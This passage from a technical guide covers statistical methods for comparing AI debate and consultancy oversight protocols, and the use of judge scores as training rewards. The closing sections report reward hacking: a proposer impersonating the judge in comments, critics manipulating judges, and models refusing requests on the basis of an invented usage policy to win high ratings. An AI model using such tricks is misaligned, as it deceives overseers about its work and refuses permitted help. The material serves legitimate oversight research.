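### Separate questions for each protocol

If a judge answers N independent questions with accuracy a, the standard error of that accuracy (the typical size of the error due to chance) is the square root of a(1 - a) / N. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors in each direction. With 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues used for each task in 2024, the interval around an accuracy of 80% extends about 7 percentage points either way.

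A comparison contains the uncertainty of both accuracies. Experimenters usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power) and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If each protocol has its own questions, then:

questions per protocol = 7.85 × (a₁(1 - a₁) + a₂(1 - a₂)) / (a₁ - a₂)²

The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and 0.84 from the 80% power. The experimenter needs 7.85 × 0.2875 / 0.0025, or about 900 questions per protocol, to distinguish 80% accuracy from 85%, and about 200 per protocol to distinguish 80% from 90%.

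The usual interval is too narrow for small samples. In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) ran simulations with 100 questions and found that the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The error is worse with fewer questions. If a judge gets all 20 questions right, the usual interval has zero width, as if the judge could never be wrong. Bowyer et al. recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which common statistics software includes. For 20 right out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

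### The same questions for both protocols

Asking the judge the same questions under both protocols usually makes the comparison more precise. Some questions are hard under any protocol, and comparing the two verdicts on each question cancels out that difficulty.

Suppose a judge answers 100 questions after a debate and, with no memory of it, after a consultancy. It is right both times on 73 questions and wrong both times on 10. It is right only after debate on 12 and only after consultancy on 5, so debate leads by 85% to 78%. McNemar's test, which *C2-Faith* (2026) explains for readers new to it, uses only the 17 questions on which the outcomes differ. If the protocols were equally good, each of these would be a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 5 in either direction is:

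p-value = 2 × (C(17,12) + C(17,13) + … + C(17,17)) / 2¹⁷ = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 = 0.14

Here C(17,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 questions out of 17. A lead of 7 points could easily be luck. A split of 13 to 4 would have given a p-value of 0.049, and twice as many questions with the same proportions (24 to 10) would give 0.02. *Judging the Judges* (2026) estimates that a comparison on 400 questions needs roughly 40 to 50 with differing outcomes. That fits this example, because if debate really wins 70% of the questions with differing outcomes, 80% power requires about 47 of them, or about 275 questions in all.

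How much pairing helps depends on how often the outcomes differ. These are the numbers for telling 80% from 85%:

| Share of questions with differing outcomes | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 29% (verdicts unrelated) | 900 |
| 20% | 620 |
| 15% | 460 |
| 10% | 310 |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of a single accuracy. By this rule of thumb, telling 80% from 85% would take about 500 questions. The number may differ for two protocols with the same judge, because they may be more or less alike than two models.

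Before-and-after studies are also paired. In the study by Carro and colleagues, 19 verdicts changed from wrong to right after debate and 4 changed from right to wrong, which gives a p-value of 0.003. The published value is 0.028, probably because it includes a correction for the study's many other tests. Accuracy did not improve significantly after consultancy, but that doesn't prove that the two changes differ. The counts give a 95% interval of about 2 to 36 points for the 19-point difference between them. This favours debate, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain.

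### More questions or more runs

Wang separates prediction noise, the variation between a model's repeated runs on the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only prediction noise, but prediction noise was typically the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models had to differ by 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level without pairing, by 8 with pairing, and by 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging.

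New questions are still better than repeated runs if the experimenter can get them. In an example from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), sampling ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference on 198 questions from about 13 points to 7.5. Using the same number of model calls to answer ten times as many questions once each would lower it to about 4. Repeated runs make sense when questions with reliable answer keys are scarce. The experimenter should then rerun the whole debate, because judging one transcript ten times doesn't average out the variation between transcripts.

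Miller advises against lowering the judge's temperature to reduce noise. Lowering it changes the judge's behaviour and can turn random variation between runs, which averaging would remove, into fixed differences between questions that remain after averaging.

### When a graded score needs fewer questions

Because the log score and the Brier score also count changes in p that stay on one side of 0.5, these graded scores can reveal a difference sooner than accuracy. But a few confident errors can make them much noisier. For a paired comparison by any score:

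questions = 7.85 × (variance of the differences) / (average difference)²

Each difference is the score after debate minus the score after consultancy on one question. Here is an invented set of 100 questions on which debate raises accuracy from 78% to 82%:

| Questions | p after consultancy | p after debate |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 15 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
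| 3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

If two of the 15 questions in the third row are changed so that p is 0.001 after consultancy on one and 0.001 after debate on the other, the two errors cancel out in the average difference but not in its variance.

| Score | Questions needed, original set | Questions needed, with two confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 480 | 480 |
| Log score, floor 0.001 | 160 | 2,650 |
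| Log score, floor 0.01 | 160 | 1,050 |
| Log score, floor 0.05 | 160 | 410 |
| Brier score | 170 | 290 |

Without the confident errors, the log score needs a third as many questions as accuracy, but with them it needs more than five times as many at the lowest floor. The Brier score needs fewer questions than accuracy in both cases.

The best evidence for graded scores comes from evaluations of language models, not of judges. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, compared the usual metrics of 30 benchmarks, such as accuracy, with bits per byte, which is the negative log-probability a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length. Bits per byte is therefore closely related to the log score. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation of one model's score near the end of its training.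 Switching to bits per byte raised this ratio from 10.0 to 31.5 for the average score over all 30 benchmarks, from 1.2 to 7.0 for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 for MBPP, a set of programming tasks.

The better ratio also led to better decisions. When Heineman and colleagues used small models to predict which of two larger models would score higher, they were right for 77.0% of pairs with the usual metrics and 83.7% with bits per byte. But on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, the share of correct predictions fell from 73.3% to 72.7%, and on SQuAD, a reading test, the error in predicting a large model's score rose from 7.6% to 27.8%.

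The gain will probably be smaller in an oversight experiment. It was largest on tasks that small models could hardly do, where accuracy stays near zero even as the probability of the right answer rises. A judge choosing between two answers starts near 50%, so its accuracy can change from the outset.

The larger numbers in the table above are rough because the formula assumes that averages follow a bell curve. Extreme values skew the estimated difference in log score, and *Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) warns that this can remain a problem even with a lot of data.

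A pilot run gives the variance for the formula, but it can miss rare errors. If the judge makes a confident error on 1% of questions, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none. The experimenter should name the main score before the full run, because picking whichever score turns out significant makes false positives more likely. A significant difference in log score doesn't establish a difference in accuracy, so if an overseer will act on verdicts alone, the experiment needs enough questions to detect a difference in accuracy.

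### Keeping related verdicts together

A study with two answer orders and two assigned sides gets 512 verdicts per protocol from only 128 questions. If all four verdicts on a question always agreed, treating them as independent would make the error bars half as wide as they should be. Kenton and colleagues avoided part of this problem by averaging the two answer orders before calculating their intervals.

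Treating a judge's two verdicts on a question as independent can also exaggerate the uncertainty. If the judge believes every consultant, for example, its accuracy is exactly 50% on every question.

Questions about the same text are related too. Miller found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on one reading test, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

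The bootstrap handles all of these cases, and works for scores such as macro-F1 that aren't simple averages:

1. Put everything that belongs to one question into a block: both answer orders, both assigned sides, all repeated runs and both protocols. If several questions share a story, make the story the block.
2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original data. Some will appear twice and others not at all.
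3. Calculate each score for both protocols on this new sample, and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the confidence interval.

If a few people judged many questions each, the experimenter should also resample people and report the wider interval. If the judge refused or gave an unreadable reply to a question under either protocol, the paired comparison has to leave that question out. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a study of weak models that review the work of stronger ones, compares only the cases that both methods decided and reports next to each test how many cases each method decided.

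### A bootstrap with several comparisons

Elasky and colleagues used this method in 2026 to compare debate with open consultancy. They resampled whole tasks 10,000 times for each of their five pairs of models, using only tasks with valid results in every format.

With five tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is well above 5%. Holm's correction addresses this. The experimenter orders the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 5, the next with 0.05 / 4, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

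| Debater and judge | Tasks | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, with 95% interval | p-value | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 976 | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) | below 0.001 | 0.010 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 120 | 14.0 points (6.1 to 22.7) | below 0.001 | 0.0125 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 120 | 15.7 points (6.2 to 25.8) | 0.003 | 0.017 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 976 | 1.4 points (-0.9 to 3.7) | 0.234 | 0.025 |
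| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 976 | -0.2 points (-3.4 to 3.1) | 0.930 | not reached |

The task counts are for the full sets, before exclusions of less than 5%. The first two pairs have the same gain, but the interval is more than twice as wide with 120 puzzles as with 976 programming problems. The puzzle interval may still be too narrow, since Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals for F1 scores are too narrow in small samples. Both puzzle intervals start 6 points above zero, so debate probably did help.

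The first three results pass and the fourth fails. However, the study contains about 30 such comparisons, and Elasky and colleagues divided them into separate families without correcting across them. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would set a threshold of 0.0017 for all 30, and the Opus result would not meet it. Separate families are defensible if the experimenter declares them in advance. The software library *evalci* (2026) is stricter and corrects over every comparison it runs, so that users can't count only those they choose to report.

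### Leaving out the most extreme answers

For the log score, the experimenter should repeat the analysis without the few questions on which the two protocols differ most, regardless of which protocol scored higher on them. Removing five out of 400 is reasonable, as long as the experimenter fixes the number in advance and removes the same questions from both protocols. If the lead disappears, it depended on those five questions, and the report should include them with the judge's answers. The main result should still be the one from all the questions, because rare confident errors may be what an overseer is worried about.

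### A specimen results table

All numbers in this table are invented. A model judge answered the same 400 questions under both protocols, after stating its initial probabilities in a separate conversation. Intervals are 95%, and the last column gives the paired differences (debate minus consultancy).

| Measure | Debate | Consultancy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% (77.9 to 85.5) | 76.0% (71.6 to 79.9) | 6.0 points (2.1 to 9.9) |
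| Questions right under this protocol only | 44 | 20 | p-value 0.004 |
| Log score, p limited to 0.01–0.99 | -0.438 (-0.494 to -0.382) | -0.605 (-0.696 to -0.514) | 0.167 (0.082 to 0.253) |
| Answers changed by the limits | 1 | 3 | |
| Log score without the 5 most extreme questions | -0.430 (-0.482 to -0.377) | -0.570 (-0.654 to -0.486) | 0.140 (0.066 to 0.214) |
| Brier score | 0.137 (0.118 to 0.157) | 0.187 (0.158 to 0.216) | -0.050 (-0.076 to -0.023) |
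| Average calibration error | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.07) | 0.10 (0.06 to 0.14) | -0.06 (-0.10 to -0.02) |
| Signed belief shift in p | 0.18 (0.15 to 0.20) | 0.16 (0.13 to 0.19) | 0.02 (-0.01 to 0.05) |
| Absolute belief shift in p | 0.27 (0.25 to 0.28) | 0.33 (0.32 to 0.34) | -0.06 (-0.08 to -0.04) |

Consultancy shifted this judge's probabilities more than debate did, but left the judge less accurate and more overconfident. The signed shift, which rewards exaggeration, is nearly the same for the two protocols. A real table would also have a column for the unaided judge.

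## Using the judge's score as a training reward

A badly chosen score only misleads the experimenter in an evaluation, but in training it changes the agents. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earned higher rewards more likely. The agents therefore gradually come to behave in whatever way scores well.

The score rewards an agent for the judge's belief in the answer the agent defends, whether or not that answer is true. An agent that convinces the judge of the false claim that the supersonic aircraft was on a test flight gets the same reward as one that convinces it of the truth. A proper score gives the judge a reason to report its real belief, but the agent gains from honesty only if the true answer is easier to defend, which agent score difference measures. The judge's mistakes also do lasting harm because, as Elasky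 and colleagues point out, approving wrong answers teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable.

### One choice under four rewards

Suppose an agent can choose between two speeches. Speech A always leaves the judge with a probability of 0.6 for the agent's answer. Speech B is bolder and leaves the judge at 0.95 or 0.35, with equal chance. If x is the judge's probability for the agent's answer, the average rewards are:

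| Reward | Speech A | Speech B | Better speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability, x | 0.600 | 0.650 | B |
| Log-odds, log(x / (1 - x)) | 0.405 | 1.163 | B |
| Logarithm, log x | -0.511 | -0.551 | A |
| Win, 1 if x is above 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | A |

The probability reward is neutral towards risk. Ten percentage points are worth the same anywhere on the scale, so only the average matters.

The log reward, which Michael and colleagues used for their human debaters, makes an agent cautious. A fall in the judge's probability from 0.6 to 0.35 lowers the reward by 0.54, while a larger rise, from 0.6 to 0.95, adds only 0.46.

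Rewarding an agent with log-odds encourages it to avoid risks when the judge gives its answer a probability below 0.5 and to take them when the probability is above 0.5. Log-odds also have no upper limit, so the reward keeps growing as the judge approaches certainty. This gives the agent a strong incentive to look for tricks that remove the judge's last doubts.

Under the win reward, an agent avoids risk when it is ahead and takes risks when it is behind. If a safe speech leaves the judge's probability at 0.45 and a reckless one moves it to either 0.55 or 0.05 with equal chance, this reward favours the reckless speech, even though it lowers the average probability to 0.30. The other three rewards favour the safe speech.

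In a debate, the log reward has the further drawback that the two debaters' total reward depends on how confident the judge is. The total is -1.39 if the judge is undecided and -3.05 if the judge assigns 0.95 to one side. Debaters who each expect to win half the time would therefore both earn more, on average, by leaving the judge undecided. Probability and log-odds rewards avoid this because they always sum to 1 and 0, respectively, so one debater's gain is the other's loss.

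### Which reward trained the best debaters

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes an early training run that used log-odds as the reward. Versions of Claude 2 were trained to write one argument for each answer to questions about a story the judge could not read. The judge was trained on the correct answers at the same time, and its accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. But it was not clearly more accurate with stronger debaters, so the improvement probably came from the judge's own training.

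Arnesen and colleagues compared the rewards directly in 2024, using Llama 3 8B, a small open model, as the debater and their fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo as a fixed judge. They had the debater write two speeches for the same side at each turn and trained it to prefer the better one. The strength of the preference depended on the rewards:

target probability of preferring speech 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(-γ(r₁ - r₂)))

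Here r₁ and r₂ are the rewards of the two speeches, and the constant γ sets how strongly a difference between them counts. The researchers adjusted γ for each type of reward so that the preferred speeches had the same total weight. Any difference in the results should then come from the shape of the reward rather than its size.

| Trained on | Rounds won against the starting model | Against a model trained only on which speech was better | Against a model trained on plain confidence |
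|---|---|---|---|
| Log of the judge's confidence | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Log-odds of the judge's confidence | 76% | 71% | 42% |

The probability reward, which is the judge's plain confidence, therefore won narrowly. This is weaker evidence about attitudes to risk than it appears, because the researchers averaged the judge's confidence over the two debates that followed each opening speech before taking the logarithm. Under this method, speech B in the example would have an average confidence of 0.65 and beat speech A under the log reward too. Win rates also measure persuasion, not whether the judge reached the right answer.

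Arnesen and colleagues used plain confidence as the reward in their main runs. Training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, although they were not rewarded for the judge being right. Training a consultant raised the share of verdicts in its favour from 36% to 50% but did not make the judge more accurate. The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultant repeated itself. When an untrained GPT-4o replaced the original judge, the debaters' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 with their earlier ones. The correlation for the consultants was only 0.51, apparently because the consultant had learned what worked on the original judge in particular.

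A comparison outside debate also favours the probability reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on the output of a reward model, which predicts which response people will prefer. The difference between the reward model's raw scores for two responses is its predicted log-odds that people will prefer one to the other. The table shows how often another model, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's responses to the starting model's, after adjusting for length.

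| Reward | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw score (log-odds scale) | 0.1% |
| Log of the preference probability | 47.6% |
| Raw score rescaled to a fixed range | 67.0% |
| Preference probability | 70.8% |

The raw score kept rising during training while the responses got worse, a pattern called reward hacking. Rescaling the raw score to a fixed range worked nearly as well as using the probability, which suggests that limiting the reward's range matters more than the exact shape of the curve. The log version also used a different reference point, so the table does not isolate the effect of the logarithm. The advantage of the probability reward was smaller with GRPO, a training method that compares several attempts at the same prompt.

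### Training a model to give better answers

Arnesen's debaters defended assigned answers, so their training could not show whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate. Kenton and colleagues tested this in a study published in August 2026. One model solves a mathematics problem as the proposer, then argues as the critic that the solution is wrong. A weaker judge that does not learn during training then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.

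Apart from penalties for format and length, the proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of eight votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. This estimates the probability reward from repeated verdicts. The win reward would instead give 1 to the side with the majority.

The main result is the accuracy of the proposer's answers. Kenton and colleagues explain that a deployed model would give only its first answer, and that the critic exists solely to make the training reward more accurate.

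| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading a critique | 4 | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key. The gain is only 2 points, and the statistics overstate its certainty by treating repeated attempts at one problem as independent. After peaking, accuracy fell with the judge alone but stayed close to its peak with debate. This matters more than the 2-point gain because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

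With the judge alone, the proposer learned to insert comments pretending to be the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Tricks like these work on almost any problem, which may explain why the judge's approval rose nearly as much on new problems as on the training problems. Testing on new problems therefore won't reveal the hacking unless the experimenter has the answers to those problems.

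The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it won almost every debate and the proposer's accuracy collapsed, so the main runs limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. This limit can also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle mistake. Most of the critics were told to confirm correct solutions but rewarded for getting solutions rejected, and late in training they rarely conceded.

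### When the judge gets worse but the answers improve

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on school competition problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The proposer's accuracy rose to a level between that of a model trained on the judge alone and that of a model trained on the answer key.

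In the longer version of the debate, the judge became much less accurate. The critic had learned to condemn every proposal harshly, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. The researchers report only one random seed and had worked harder on the debate prompts than on the baseline prompts, so they treat the gain in accuracy as preliminary.

The proposer could keep improving because its training compared its rewards from debates on the same problem. The researchers generated eight debates on each problem and subtracted the proposer's average reward from each of its rewards, so a critic that lowers all eight rewards equally has no effect on what the proposer learns.

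The suspicious judge from the discussion of agent score difference, who gave true answers 0.30 and false ones 0.10, would reject every proposal. Under the probability or log reward, a correct proposal would still receive more than a wrong one. Under the win reward, both would receive zero, and the proposer would learn nothing from the comparison. A judge with poor accuracy can therefore still provide useful rewards if the reward reflects differences in probability that accuracy ignores.

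Kenton and colleagues suspect that Wells and colleagues' problems were too easy for the Qwen model, leaving it less to learn about solving or criticising them. The two studies also differ in their models and word limits, so it isn't clear which difference explains why the judge held up in only one of them.

Training the judge's side on a proper score does not guarantee informative strategies either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used the Brier score to train one model to assign probabilities to claims, while another model learned to exploit its errors. Both ended up with uninformative strategies. Each model had only a billion parameters, so this is weak evidence about capable models.

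### What an evaluation without training can predict

Evaluating untrained agents can show whether correct answers receive higher rewards than wrong ones at the start of training, and so in which direction the first steps are likely to go. The experimenter should check this by collecting several attempts at each problem and measuring how often a correct attempt receives a higher reward than a wrong one, because the judge's overall accuracy doesn't compare attempts at the same problem.

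Best-of-N selection imitates some of the pressure of training by generating many answers and keeping the one the judge scores highest. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) applied this method to Claude Sonnet 4.6, with smaller open models as judges. On ten programming problems, stronger selection raised the judge's scores and lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this. The experiment reproduced, without training, both the hacking and the benefit of a critic that Kenton and colleagues found.

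However, selection can find only behaviour that the model already shows occasionally, whereas training can reinforce a very rare habit, such as impersonating the judge, and carry it from one problem to the next. Selection also can't reveal differences between reward shapes when each answer has a single score, because the probability, its logarithm and its log-odds all rank the answers the same way.

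Results from the two methods differ on whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment found no significant gain from selecting the most effective critiques. In preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues, however, a critic that didn't learn was no better than no critic. This may be because a proposer has to train for a while before it learns to beat a fixed critic. Arcadia's main experiments also had only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small gain.

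Arcadia Alignment regards success under best-of-N selection as necessary, but not sufficient, for a protocol to work in training. Even this requirement may be too strict, because a critic may add little at first, when the proposer has not yet learned to fool the judge, and become valuable later. Similarly, Elasky and colleagues found no measurable benefit from rebuttals in an evaluation but left open whether they help in training. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal helped in training when they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and restricting it to short replies, but not with the normal judge.

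Two judges with similar scores in an evaluation can also have very different effects in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained judges to imitate the ratings of a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b. Judges that reasoned before rating agreed with gpt-oss-120b only slightly more than judges that didn't. Yet models trained with the non-reasoning judges' ratings as the reward soon earned rising rewards while their ratings from gpt-oss-120b fell.

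Models trained on the reasoning judges earned high ratings from gpt-oss-120b as well, by refusing the request, citing an invented usage policy that prohibited it, and adding an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The same trick worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge of a public benchmark. A more capable judge is therefore not a safe substitute for an answer key. During training, the experimenter should keep testing saved versions of the model on problems with known answers, without using those answers in the reward.
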